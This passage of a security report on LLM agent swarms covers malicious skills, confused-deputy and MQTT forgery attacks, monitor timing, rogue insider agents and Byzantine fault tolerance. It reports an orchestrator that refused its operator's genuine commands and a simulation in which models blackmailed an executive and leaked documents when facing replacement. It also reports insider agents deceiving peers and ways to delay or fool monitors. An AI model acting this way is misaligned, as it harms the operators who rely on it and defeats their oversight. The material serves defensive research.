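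This client doesn't need to steal anything to work, because the host supplies the network connection and disk space, the outside server supplies the key, and the agent supplies the name. The danger lies in the inbox file, since the client doesn't run commands that arrive in messages. The client saves text from strangers in that file, and an agent that trusts files in its workspace may act on it. ClawHub's *ClawSwarm Real-Time Client* audit warns users not to let an agent obey the file automatically and suggests that they monitor it or replace it regularly.

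### How serious ClawSwarm was

ClawSwarm was arguably an odd but mostly open project. The main skill downloads no programs, and all 65 antivirus vendors in ClawHub's audit rated it clean. Its description invites agents to join a network and earn money, and according to the audit it connects to the network "openly". The real-time client also does what its title suggests. This defence is much weaker for Cron Helper, since a user who wants to schedule a job has no reason to expect the agent to join a network.

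Parts of the main skill look careless. The script saves a secret, but the written examples use the agent's identifier as the password instead. Part of ClawHub's complaint about the real-time client was that the skill's metadata didn't mention the key or the inbox file that the code uses.

The scanners on ClawHub gave conflicting verdicts on these skills. The table lists the verdicts for the two skills above and two others from ClawHub. *ClawSwarm Jobs* is a job board from the same publisher. *The Swarm*, from another publisher, creates a cryptocurrency wallet and enrols the agent in a different network.

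| Listing | VirusTotal | OpenClaw's own scanner |
|---|---|---|
| ClawSwarm | Suspicious | Suspicious (medium confidence) |
| ClawSwarm Real-Time Client | Benign | Suspicious (high confidence) |
| ClawSwarm Jobs | Benign | Suspicious (medium confidence) |
| The Swarm | Suspicious | Benign (medium confidence) |

Antivirus engines mostly scan for harmful programs, so they detect little in these skills. The disputed part is an instruction to obey a web page. Whether that is an attack depends on who controls the page and what the user agreed to.

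The number of agents that ClawSwarm enrolled is uncertain, but it was probably far below 9,800, because a download may be a scanner's copy, a researcher's, or a second copy for the same person. In mid-April ClawHub showed 450 downloads of the main skill, 89 of the real-time client and 15 of the job board, with no current or past installations of any of them. Users could still have copied a downloaded package into place by hand, which the registry may not count. The publisher, who had a reason to make the network look busy, claimed "66+ agents", or about one for every 150 of the 9,800 downloads. Some of those agents may have joined without a skill or belonged to the publisher, and some may have registered once but never followed the half-hourly instructions.

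The evidence doesn't support the claim of "crypto mining" in ThreatCluster's headline. Mining means spending computing power to earn newly created coins, but the summary under the headline describes only registration and the creation of wallets without users' consent. ClawHub's pages describe payment for tasks, and HBAR is not mined. Neither of ClawHub's pages on the main skill reports a harmful order from the server. ClawSwarm is therefore good evidence that a skill can give an outsider a standing channel to an agent, but not that anyone has used such a channel to command thousands of agents.

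Other skills have done something similar in secret. Etteib and colleagues studied 82 malicious skills that posed as harmless ones and assigned each to a single category based on its main purpose. Three (4%) were categorized as setting up a link to a command server or a remote tunnel into the machine. The true share may be higher, because a password stealer that also enrolled the agent would count only as theft. Another 34 were installers for outside software, which could include a message client.

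One skill in their study posed as a stock-analysis tool and gave an attacker access to the agent's traffic without running a client or any other extra program on the victim's machine. A line in its configuration sent the skill's requests through the attacker's proxy server, so the attacker could read the requests and change the answers.

### The missing test of an inward client

To put a client on the household's broker, a skill would have to run on one of the machines, obtain the broker's address and password, and keep a connection open. The broker would then have to accept what the client published. There is evidence for each step. Malicious skills do run on users' machines, and in Etteib and colleagues' sample, 35 of the 82 disguised skills existed mainly to steal credentials and other secrets. ClawSwarm's client stays connected using one ordinary Python file. Zhan and colleagues report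 that any client with broker credentials can impersonate any agent in their swarm.

No published test or incident appears to connect these steps. Zhan and colleagues' tests start with the client already in place. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that even if researchers have demonstrated every step of an attack separately, the whole attack is still a constructed scenario until someone observes it from beginning to end. Matsuoka applies this rule to a larger attack, in which dormant instructions reach many agents and later set off destruction, and finds no public record of the complete sequence up to 5 August 2026.

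*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which a worm spread through a shared chat channel between unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network. In one version, an infected agent recommended a malicious skill to others in the channel. An agent that installed the skill and followed its setup instructions copied the attacker's text into its own start-up file. From the next session on, it acted on that text and recommended the skill to the agents it met. In some trials, acting on the text meant fetching orders from the attacker's web page. This route succeeded in 82% of trials across five language models, compared with 63% overall for the three routes tested.

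The experiment covers installation, a lasting foothold, remote orders and the use of a shared channel. The infected agent posts through the account it already has, so the experiment doesn't include a new client. The channel is a chat service rather than a message broker, so the skill never has to find a broker password. The trials begin with an agent that is already infected, so they don't show how often an owner would install the first bad skill from a registry.

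The missing steps do not look technically difficult. A script that can read an agent's settings and open a connection has most of what it needs, at least where the operator has not isolated skills from the agent's files. A lack of reward may better explain why no case is known. A skill that steals passwords or joins an outside network works the same way on every machine, but a skill that commands a swarm has to be written for that swarm's topics, agent names and devices. Few criminals would do that work to control five lamps in one house, though a swarm that runs a warehouse or handles payments would be worth more effort.

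### Using the agent's own connection

An attacker may not need a new client, because Jeeves already has an approved connection to the broker and a skill can direct Jeeves to send the attacker's message. This makes Jeeves a *confused deputy*, a program with legitimate authority that someone else uses for their own ends. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user who lacked that permission named the billing file in that directory as the compiler's output file. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills, so nobody broke the access rules.

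Like that user, a skill's text can't open a file or send a message by itself. It works through what Pandey and colleagues call the agent's ambient authority, the permissions that apply to everything the agent does, whatever prompted it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise describes malicious skills that act through the agent's own authenticated sessions. On the household's broker, a message sent this way would come from Jeeves's usual client under Jeeves's usual name.

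Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, measured how readily agents use their own authority to act on text in a skill. They traced the paths by which such text could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or sending a network request, in 11 open-source agents. They then had a language model write plausible skills containing a unique marker and checked whether the marker reached the operation and whether a harmful effect followed. They confirmed 104 vulnerabilities, none of which required the skill to gain extra privileges. Only 33 of the 104 still worked when the researchers gave the agents the same text as a direct request, so packaging the text as a skill made it much more effective.

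Eight of the 11 agents have a configurable approval layer, but the researchers found that skill content still reached sensitive operations without adequate checks. OpenClaw has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without the user's approval. In 2,963 tests with 633 ordinary skills from public registries, 25.1% triggered one of the vulnerable paths, and small edits turned 15 of the skills into complete attacks.

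In August 2025, an attack on Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript software, used AI agents on developers' machines to help find data to steal. According to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package*, a malicious change on 24 August made Nx's automated build process send the project's publishing token to the attacker's server. Two days later, the attacker used the token to publish altered versions of Nx on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. Their code looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q and prompted them to list sensitive files. The code then uploaded passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallet data to public GitHub repositories.

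Kurmi (2025) reports that the malicious versions were available for just over five hours and estimates that thousands of developers may have been exposed. The Stack reported hundreds of downloads. Kurmi calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way, while Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, call it one of the first.

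The Nx attack fits Hardy's description only loosely. The user in Hardy's example lacked access to the billing file, but the Nx malware already ran with the developer's permissions and could have opened many of the files itself. The AI tools the developer had chosen to install gave the malware a capable search that its author didn't have to program. A text-only skill fits better because it can do nothing without the agent.

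An attacker inside a swarm who borrows the agent's connection needs no password and adds no new client to the broker's log. But each message depends on the model complying, and it may refuse or mention the request to the user. A separate client is easier to find, but once connected it can publish whatever its author wants without going through a model.

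## What an unauthorised client can do on the message channel

Once a skill's client has connected to the household's broker, only the broker's rules and the receiving agents' caution limit what it can do. Zhan and colleagues tested the broker in its default set-up, without a topic access list, and it accepted every hostile message they sent.

### Four hostile messages

The tests concern *provenance*, the evidence of which agent issued a message, when, and in response to what. Zhan and colleagues first checked 100 ordinary commands of five types. All carried a complete envelope, from the sender's name to the details of the action. The operator could have used these fields after a mishap to work out which agent had ordered what.

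The fields were complete because honest agents had filled them in. The researchers then acted as a malicious client and sent four kinds of message that no honest agent would send: one without a sender, one with a false sender, a replay of an earlier command, and a command published directly to a safety-critical topic.

All four work because the broker routes messages by topic alone. It forwards a message with no sender listed, and if Jeeves obeys it, the operator can't tell from the envelope who sent the order. It also forwards a message signed "Rupert", whoever wrote it, and the record then shows Rupert as the sender.

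In a replay, the client copies a genuine message and publishes it again later, and the broker handles the copy as a new message. A receiver that remembered earlier timestamps and identifiers could spot the copy, but the client can change both because nothing ties them to the rest of the message. Duplicates also occur without an attack, because MQTT's "at least once" delivery setting can deliver a message twice after a lost connection. A receiver can therefore discard duplicates, but it can't treat each one as an attack. The harm depends on the command. Repeating an order to turn off a lamp changes nothing, but repeating an order to unlock a door matters if someone has locked it in the meantime.

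An unauthorised client that publishes directly to a safety-critical topic bypasses the agent that would normally decide whether the command made sense. The client needs no language model to do this, so there is no model on the sending side that could refuse.

Zhan and colleagues list the likely consequences, such as a command running twice, but report only that the broker accepted the messages, not what the receiving agents did with each one. Jeeves might well have ignored an order with no sender, but it would have had less reason to ignore a well-formed one in Rupert's name.

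A person watching the Telegram chat might not see the forged order. In the researchers' diagram of the system, a rogue client publishes straight to an agent's inbox, bypassing the mirror topic that feeds the chat. A message therefore seems to be copied to the mirror only if its sender cooperates. Without an access list, the client could presumably also publish to the mirror and make the chat show orders that no agent had sent.

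Two features of the MQTT standard could let a hostile message reach other clients after its sender has disconnected, although the tests did not include them. According to OASIS, a sender can mark a message as *retained*, and the broker then keeps it and delivers it to later subscribers to that topic. A retained order in Jeeves's inbox could arrive again whenever Jeeves's client restarts and resubscribes, until someone replaces or clears it. A client can also leave a *will*, a message that the broker publishes if the connection ends without a normal sign-off, so an operator who cuts off an unauthorised client could trigger one last command.

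### Why encryption does not stop them

The household's messages already travel over Tailscale's encrypted network, but the broker still accepted the forgeries. Encryption stops a machine between the client and the broker from reading or changing a message. A forged message is already false when the client sends it, so the encrypted connection delivers it unchanged.

TLS, the encryption that protects most websites, protects the channel to a message broker but leaves the broker to decide who may publish or subscribe. *Security and Robustness Analysis of Encrypted Communications for Local Home Automation* (González-Escarpeta, García Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in a review of encrypted home automation. With TLS, Jeeves can verify that a message came from the broker, but not who sent it to the broker.

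OASIS suggests that a private network can give some assurance that only authorised clients are sending data. This works against a stranger's laptop but not against a skill on the Mac mini, because the network admits the machine and every program on it.

Encryption does prevent some attacks. In *Security Analysis of a Communication Protocol*, Sousa, Venâncio and colleagues (2026) built a simulated smart home with a Mosquitto broker and no encryption. They rerouted a temperature sensor's traffic through their own machine and changed the reading on the dashboard from 24.56°C to 999.9°C. Encrypting the connection and having the sensor verify the broker's identity would have prevented this.

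In another test by Sousa and colleagues, a script connected to the broker anonymously, subscribed to every topic, and recorded temperatures and whether a door was open. They recommend encryption against eavesdropping, but encryption alone would not have stopped this script, because the broker would have decrypted the readings and sent them to it as to any other subscriber. They did not test any of their proposed defences.

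### What the client can read

The script in that test used the wildcard "#", which matches every topic except those that begin with a dollar sign. Brokers mostly reserve that prefix for their own status reports. Sousa and colleagues point out that someone who kept the door and temperature readings could learn when the house is usually empty.

Zhan and colleagues found that their agents pasted whole task descriptions and file contents into messages. The household uses its swarm for research as well as to control lamps, so a listener could collect working documents along with sensor readings, without access to any agent's disk.

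The mirror topic makes this easier because it gathers the agents' messages in one place. A broker rule against broad wildcards would therefore achieve little if the broker still let any client subscribe to the mirror.

Listening also gives an attacker what they need to forge a convincing order. A skill's author can't know in advance what the household calls its agents, topics and devices, but a client that listens for a few days can learn these names, the format of a normal order and the hours when orders are common.

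The other clients receive no notice of a new subscriber. OASIS suggests that brokers watch for suspicious behaviour, including clients that try many topics and clients that connect but never send data. A silent listener fits the second description, but so might a legitimate program that only records traffic.

Many brokers on the public internet are also open to strangers. Sousa and colleagues cite a count of about 425,000 public MQTT servers, 59% of which accepted direct connections without any trust relationship. A client on one of the household's own machines doesn't need the broker to be open to the internet.

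### Taking over an agent's connection

An unauthorised client can also impersonate an agent such as Percy by connecting with Percy's identifier, which forces Percy's own client off the broker. How much the unauthorised client gains depends on the *session*, the broker's record of a client's subscriptions and undelivered messages.

OASIS requires the broker to resume a stored session if the connecting client asks for it. An intruder that connected as Percy could therefore receive Percy's messages, including those the broker had saved while Percy was away, without subscribing to anything. Once the intruder acknowledged the saved messages, the broker would no longer hold them for Percy. If Percy's client had not asked the broker to store its session, the intruder would only disconnect it.

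A phone that drops off the network is a good target because its client has a reason to ask for a stored session. An intruder who connects while Percy is offline disconnects nobody and may go unnoticed. When Percy reconnects, the intruder is disconnected, because a new connection replaces the existing one.

MQTT developers have known about this weakness since at least 2013. In *Why the spec says that in case of client ID clash*, marco.m (2013) considered changing Mosquitto to keep the existing client connected when another client connects with the same ID. Nicholas O'Leary replied that this would violate the specification, though he agreed that the rule lets one client disconnect others. The broker has little other information for deciding which client to keep. According to an answer in *connect race condition in aws iot*, on Amazon's support forum, Amazon's broker can consider only the order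 in which connections arrive.

Zhan and colleagues did not test a takeover. A broker can prevent one by accepting each identifier only with particular credentials, unless the intruder has those credentials too.

### How long a monitor has to intervene

A forged command does less harm if something can stop it before the device finishes moving. Zhan and colleagues measured the time from publication to confirmation for 150 commands.

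| Stage | Mean | 95% of runs were faster than |
|---|---|---|
| The agent publishes the command to the broker | 36.4 ms | 38 ms |
| Home Assistant reads the device's state | 28.6 ms | 31 ms |
| Home Assistant sends the command to the device | 27.6 ms | 64 ms |
| Home Assistant confirms the new state | 24.1 ms | 31 ms |
| Whole sequence | 116.7 ms | 152 ms |

Zhan and colleagues say a door lock takes about 500 ms to move, which leaves roughly 383 ms after confirmation. They conclude that an automatic monitor could intervene in that time, and would have longer with a motorised valve, which takes one to two seconds. A person could not read an alert, understand it and respond in 383 ms.

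The monitor can't use all of the 383 ms to decide, because its own order also takes time. If it waits for confirmation and then sends an order to relock the door by the same route, that order must pass through the first three stages, which takes about 93 ms. An order sent instantly would reach the lock about 209 ms after the forged command began. Subtracting the 93 ms from the 383 ms leaves the monitor about 290 ms to decide. A fixed rule can run in that time, but a call to a language model on a distant server might take longer.

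A monitor that reads Jeeves's inbox directly could start before Home Assistant has contacted the device, while one that reads only the mirror might miss a forged message that bypassed the mirror.

The lock figures are extrapolated from timings of a light. The household had no lock, and the researchers cite no source for their estimate that a lock needs 500 ms to move. By the time Home Assistant confirms that a light has changed, a monitor can only switch it back. The researchers also say that a forged unlock order causes irreversible action within 117 ms, which doesn't fit their 500 ms estimate.

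An attacker could also slow the broker down. Sousa and colleagues flooded their broker with 3,000 clients that tried to publish 100,000 messages, and delivery times rose from 6–8 ms to more than 60 seconds. Zhan and colleagues saw no slowdown when they sent 100 small messages in quick succession, a far lighter load. If a flood began just after a forged unlock order went through, a monitor that relied on the same broker could be a minute late.

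### What a monitor needs to know

A fast monitor only helps if it can tell a forged order from a genuine one. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical agents, argues that the receiver of a claim has to establish who issued it, whether the sender has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it.

A monitor in the household sees the same message as Jeeves, with whatever name the sender typed. It could check the message against a list of what Rupert may order, but a forger who signs as Rupert would pass the check for anything on that list.

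Independent evidence is more useful. The monitor might check whether a motion sensor has detected anyone at the door, or ask the operator over Telegram. The sensor check may be fast enough, because reading a device's state took about 29 ms. The operator would almost certainly reply too late, unless the monitor held the order until the reply arrived.

The monitor could also follow a rule that ignores the sender, such as never unlocking the door between midnight and six. This would stop the forgery but also lock out a resident who comes home late. An attacker can also exploit an overcautious monitor by sending messages that make it block honest requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated a similar attack on individual models, in which hostile prompts or tampered training led the safeguards to reject legitimate requests.

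### When the orchestrator refused its operator

Something similar happened by accident in the household after the researchers sent their forged messages. Rupert began to treat everything on the MQTT channel as potentially hostile and refused even genuine commands from the operator until a person confirmed the situation over Telegram. Zhan and colleagues call this *induced trust erosion* and describe it as denial of service through "induced paranoia". An attacker who wanted this effect would not need the agent to believe a forgery, and obvious forgeries might work better than subtle ones.

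This was one unplanned observation, and the researchers did not repeat it under controlled conditions. They don't report how many forged messages it took, how long the refusals lasted or whether other models reacted the same way.

Rupert may have refused because the forged messages stayed in its context. *CoAgent* (2026), a study of how agents share data, describes an agent's context as append-only within a session, meaning that each new step adds to the history and removes nothing. If that is why Rupert refused, a new session might have ended the refusals, unless Rupert had saved its suspicions to long-term memory. Nobody appears to have tested this.

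Rupert's caution was arguably reasonable, since it had evidence that someone was forging messages and could not tell which were genuine. The Telegram confirmation worked because it came through a route the forger did not control.

Zhan and colleagues argue that only this kind of agent could fail this way, since a conventional program would not "decide" to distrust its channel because of what the messages contained. But an attacker can also make conventional security tools lock out legitimate users. Sousa and colleagues recommend a tool that temporarily blocks an address after repeated failed logins. On the Mac mini, a skill's client shares an address with Rupert's client, so if it guessed passwords, it could get both blocked. The operator can look up how many failed logins trigger the block, but no one has documented how many forged messages would make Rupert stop listening to the channel.

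*To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes the closest published experiment. The attacker intercepts messages to one agent and rewrites them to make the system refuse its task. The attack's success rate is the share of requests that the system refuses. In the household, by contrast, refusal was a side effect of messages that the researchers had sent for another purpose.

Other research has mostly found agents too trusting. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) identifies language models' lack of scepticism towards incoming messages as a basic weakness of multi-agent systems. The two findings are compatible, since an agent may accept a single plausible forgery and still reject everything after a series of crude ones. Making agents more suspicious would reduce the first problem but could worsen the second, unless they could also reliably check who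 sent a message.

### State drift without an attacker

Zhan and colleagues also saw their agents disagree about the state of a shared task even though no one had sent a hostile message. The agents had no common file store, so they sent each other full copies of task descriptions, and within minutes the copies differed. One agent took part in an experiment over MQTT, but its own Telegram session had no record of it.

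*CoAgent* explains that a value an agent reads enters its context as a fixed premise. If another agent then changes the original, the first agent continues to act on the old value until it rereads it or receives an update. For example, if Rupert tells Percy that a lamp should stay on until ten and later changes the time to nine in its own copy, Percy will keep planning for ten.

Drift is common in other multi-agent systems. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a test in which four agents wrote to the same shared entry at once, and some of their work was silently overwritten in all 20 trials. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined problems reported by practitioners and found that the most common failures of memory and shared state were lost context (42 reports) and inconsistent state (36).

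Zhan and colleagues group drift with forgery and induced distrust, and attribute all three to unauthenticated messaging. That explanation fits forgery and distrust better than drift, because Percy would still have an authentic but outdated instruction even if every agent could prove it wrote its messages. Drift can also help an attacker, because an operator who finds two agents with conflicting instructions may assume an ordinary mix-up.

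The researchers' remedy was a shared record in Git, which tracks versions of files. An agent can compare its copy with the current version, and conflicting changes become visible. Dewey, the swarm's record-keeping agent, maintains the record from the mirrored MQTT traffic. The researchers don't measure how well this works, and the record doesn't verify who sent a message. If a forged message appears in the mirrored traffic and Dewey records it, it becomes part of the history that other agents consult, while a forged message that bypasses the mirror is missing from that history.

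### Does architecture matter more than the model?

Zhan and colleagues conclude from their measurements that where agents run and how they communicate determine security more than any defence in the model or its prompt. In their comparison, a cloud-hosted agent with excellent safeguards still sends its working context to an outside company, while an unguarded local agent sends nothing out and allows a monitor to react quickly.

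The experiments don't test this comparison. The researchers neither varied the model's defences and the architecture separately nor measured how often attacks succeeded, and the test would have required both. They also excluded prompt injection, the main target of many model-level defences.

Their data on outgoing traffic are also inconclusive. The local session sent no data outside the private network, while ten calls to OpenAI's service sent about 65 kilobytes. But Jeeves also uses a model on a provider's servers, so the local session evidently included no model calls. The researchers acknowledge that the two workloads did not match and call the comparison directional.

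The forgery results come from one household with one broker on default settings, and the researchers tested no mitigations. An access list could have blocked some of the four messages without moving an agent or replacing the broker. The results are therefore better evidence of how the operator had configured the channel than of whether agents should run locally or in the cloud.

Induced distrust is evidence against the broad conclusion, because the broker delivered the operator's genuine commands and the orchestrator decided not to carry them out. A different model might have obeyed them. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhan and colleagues take the more moderate position that defences are necessary in both the infrastructure and the agent.

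*EdgeCitadel* (2026), a poster on a system that replaced a plain MQTT relay, argues that designers should treat messaging as a central part of a swarm rather than as hidden infrastructure. The new system keeps durable message streams and traces that an operator can audit. The poster describes functional tests, not attacks, so it doesn't show that the design resists forgery. But a model can't reliably detect a perfect copy of another agent's message from the text alone, so for that attack the channel's evidence about the sender matters more than the receiving model's caution.

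## Rogue agents that hold valid credentials

Suppose Percy, the household's phone agent, has begun to work against the household. It connects with its own password and signs its messages with its own name, in the format the other agents expect. It doesn't need to forge a signature, as an unauthorised client signing as "Rupert" would. When Rupert asks the group which of two research findings has better support, Percy argues for the weaker one. Nothing in the message would cause the broker to block it, and the record correctly shows that Percy sent it.

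*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, uses the term *member adversary* for an attacker who controls one or more of the participating agents. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and a linked study, *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), measure what such an attacker can do through conversation alone. In both, the insider receives only the messages an ordinary member would. It can't change another agent's instructions or memory, so it can influence the others only through the messages it sends and the decisions it declares. A deployed agent would also have whatever tools and devices its operator had given it.

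### How an agent turns rogue

A malicious skill can make an agent serve an attacker, either for a single message, as a confused deputy, or persistently, through the agent's long-term memory. The other agents then interact with an agent that still has its valid credentials but pursues the attacker's aims.

Messages from other agents can have a similar effect. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *attack agents*, which the attacker controls, from *infected agents*, which start with the right answer and switch to the wrong one during the discussion. An infected agent passes on a claim it has accepted, with no hidden aim, and the claim looks to the next agent like a second, independent opinion.

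An agent may also work against its operator without any outside attacker. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this in simulation by giving models from several developers an ordinary business goal and access to email at a fictional company. The models then learned that the company planned to replace them or had adopted a conflicting goal, and some responded by blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents. The researchers had deliberately left the models few harmless ways to reach their goal, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. The experiments therefore showed that agents can act this way, but not how often deployed agents would.

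The operator can limit the damage without knowing why an agent went rogue, but the repair depends on the cause. If the cause was a malicious skill, the operator has to remove the skill and whatever it wrote to memory. An agent infected by a false claim may recover once someone corrects the claim in its context. If the model itself is the problem, clearing the agent's memory won't help, and the operator may need a different model or a narrower role for the agent.

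### One insider in a number game

Sun and colleagues measured how much one insider could disrupt a group trying to reach a simple agreement. Four agents, all running GPT-4o, start at random whole-number positions between 0 and 20 on a line. In each round, every agent sends a short message and chooses its next position. The three honest agents try to meet at one position within ten rounds, while the insider tries to keep them apart.

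The researchers told each honest agent to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral, which gives ten possible groups of three. They ran every group 50 times with each kind of insider. The *prompted* insider was an ordinary model with hidden instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. The *trained* insider had learned from simulated games which positions did the most damage. In games without an insider, another neutral agent took its place.

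The table gives the share of games in which the honest agents agreed, for four of the ten groups and for all ten together.

| Honest agents | No insider | Prompted insider | Trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggestible | 96% | 72% | 82% |
| Two stubborn, one suggestible | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| One of each kind | 96% | 98% | 82% |
| Two stubborn, one neutral | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| All ten groups | 95% | 86% | 83% |

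With 500 games in each column, the drop from 95% is too large to be chance. The three-point gap between the two insiders could easily be chance, and the prompted insider did more damage in five of the ten groups while the trained one did more in the other five. Games lasted an average of 4.3 rounds without an insider, 4.6 with the prompted one and 4.9 with the trained one.

In the group with two stubborn agents and one neutral agent, agreement rose with either insider, from 41 of 50 games to 46 and 48. Luck and the scoring may each explain part of the increase. Sun and colleagues count only agreement among the honest agents, so four agents had to agree when there was no insider and only three when there was one.

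The trained insider didn't need to know the other agents' temperaments in advance. A version that inferred them from one observed game classified every agent correctly and limited agreement to 84%, almost the same result. The insider chose only a position, and a fixed template supplied the words, so the experiment is better evidence about disruption than about persuasion.

### A trained persuader

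Ju and colleagues let a trained insider choose its own words. They first repeated the number game with three honest agents, one stubborn, one suggestible and one neutral, all running Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. Without an attack, these agents agreed in 46% of games, compared with 96% for the same mix on GPT-4o, so the choice of model may matter more than the presence of an insider. The trained insider reduced agreement to 14%.

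Simpler insiders also reduced agreement considerably, to 32% for a prompted insider and 30% for one that picked its positions at random. In a group that already struggles to agree, a malfunctioning agent may therefore be as disruptive as one instructed to sabotage the others.

The second test was a debate over multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. It worked as follows.

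1. Three honest agents and the insider each gave an answer and a short argument.
2. Each agent read the others' responses and could change its answer. The insider always argued for the same wrong option.
3. After three rounds, the majority answer among the honest agents became the group's decision. The insider's vote did not count.

The researchers ran 1,200 debates in each condition. The honest agents' final answers were correct 69% of the time without an attack, 43% under the strongest attack from earlier research, and 25% with the trained insider. Training accounted for most of the effect, because the same model without training or planning reduced accuracy only to 61%. The insider ran on a 4-billion-parameter model, less than half the size of the models it persuaded.

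Ju and colleagues found that the insider had learned three techniques: presenting a derivation that seemed to lead to the wrong option, asserting that option confidently, and claiming that the group already agreed on it. An honest agent can check a claim of agreement by counting the other agents' answers. But it has to rework the problem to find the flaw in a derivation, and the insider succeeds if the agent accepts the derivation instead.

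The attack also worked on four other sets of questions, and it still worked when the researchers reworded the honest agents' instructions. In the number game, it remained effective with eight honest agents and with up to 50 rounds. It was the strongest attack against four of six other language models but had no effect on Gemma-3-12B.

The damage also depended on the insider's position in the network. It was greatest when the insider could write to every honest agent, and smaller when it could write to two. The insider had no effect from the end of a chain, or when its only contact was a stubborn agent at the centre of a star. If Percy doesn't need to message Jeeves, an operator who blocks those messages therefore limits persuasion as well as direct commands.

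Several conditions favoured the insider. It knew the honest agents' instructions, had records of several thousand of their debates, and could improve over several thousand live ones. Percy could collect records from the household's mirror topic, but a small household might take years to hold that many debates. The honest agents also had no tools for looking up an answer. In the household, Jeeves can read a lamp's state from Home Assistant, so a false claim that the lamp is off shouldn't convince it.

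### What a Byzantine agreement can guarantee

Computer scientists studied treacherous members of a group long before language models existed. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who have to agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. The honest generals must all follow the same plan, and if the commander is honest, it must be the commander's plan.

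If messages carry no signatures, *n* participants can tolerate *f* traitors only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

A group of three therefore tolerates no traitors. Suppose that Rupert should send the same order to Percy and Jeeves, who then compare what they received. Jeeves has an order to switch the lamp off, but Percy reports an order to switch it on. There are two possible explanations:

- Rupert is honest and ordered "off", and Percy is lying about it.
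- Rupert is the traitor and gave the two agents different orders.

Jeeves has the same messages in both cases. If Rupert is honest, Jeeves has to obey and switch the lamp off, so it must do the same whenever it has these messages. By the same reasoning, an honest Percy must always follow the order it received. When Rupert is the traitor, Jeeves therefore chooses "off" and Percy chooses "on", and the honest agents disagree. No rule for comparing messages can prevent this. The proof for larger groups is similar. If *n* is 3*f* or less, the participants can be divided into three camps of at most *f* members each, and the camps face the same problem as the three agents.

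Adding a fourth agent solves the problem when there is only one traitor. Rupert sends the order to Percy, Jeeves and Dewey. Each of them tells the other two what it received, then follows the majority. If Percy lies, Jeeves still has "off" from Rupert and Dewey. If Rupert is the traitor, the other three are honest, so they all end up with the same three reports and reach the same majority.

The household's original three-agent swarm therefore couldn't tolerate even one traitor under these rules. The later five-agent version could tolerate one, and so could the remaining four agents if Dewey kept records but took no part in the exchange. Tolerating two traitors would require seven agents.

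The bound also assumes that each agent knows who sent each message. On the household's default broker, any client can write another agent's name in the envelope, so one traitor could pose as several agents and make the count unreliable. With reliable signatures, Percy and Jeeves could show each other proof if Rupert signed two contradictory orders. If messages also arrive within a known time, signatures let honest agents agree despite any number of traitors. If messages may take arbitrarily long, as when Percy's phone drops off the network, the 3*f* + 1 requirement applies even with signatures.

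Yang and colleagues point out that the share of bad members can change during a task when agents can join or start copies of themselves. A rule that tolerates one traitor in four offers little protection if the traitor can create two more agents and have them counted as members.

### Why honest agents can still be wrong

A Byzantine protocol makes honest members reach the same decision, but it guarantees a correct decision only in the narrow sense that they follow the commander if the commander is honest. The debates that Ju and colleagues ran had three honest agents and one insider, the most insiders that the bound allows in a group of four. The agents were not running a Byzantine protocol, but one would not have addressed the main problem. The insider could send the same argument to all the honest agents and persuade them to change their answers. They would then report their new answers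 truthfully, and the protocol would deliver the wrong answer to all of them.

Agreement is also weak evidence when the agents are alike. Yang and colleagues note that shared models, prompts or sources can cause several agents to make the same mistake, which makes a majority answer look better supported than it is. The household has some protection because its three original agents use models from three different companies, but all three might still rely on the same misleading document.

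Ju and colleagues tested three defences that borrow from research on Byzantine faults. W-MSR discards outlying values before an agent updates its own, CP-WBFT gives more weight to more confident agents, and SAC has each agent filter the messages it receives by their meaning. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they exposed the honest agents' model to attacks and trained it to keep the answer it had given without an attack.

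| Defence | Agreement in the number game, under attack | Debate accuracy, no attack | Debate accuracy, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 69% | 25% |
| W-MSR | 23% | 68% | 46% |
| CP-WBFT | 14% | 68% | 32% |
| SAC | 14% | 68% | 37% |
| Adversarial training | not tested | 71% | 69% |

In the debates, the filters recovered at most about half of the lost accuracy. A well-written argument for a wrong answer is not necessarily an outlier, and its author may sound more confident than the honest agents. Filters can also do harm. Even without an attack, SAC reduced agreement in the number game from 46% to 25%.

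Adversarial training worked much better. It also raised accuracy under the strongest earlier attack from 43% to 68%, so the model had learned to resist more than one insider's methods. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, which suggests that the training did not make agents stick to their mistakes. However, the test used exam questions, and reluctance to change its answers might do more harm to an agent that has to revise its plan when another agent reports new information.

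The researchers did not retrain the insider against any of these defences, so the 69% in the table was measured against an attacker that had not adapted to the training. A household that rents its models from outside companies can't do this training itself and would have to rely on the providers to do it.

### How a false answer spreads

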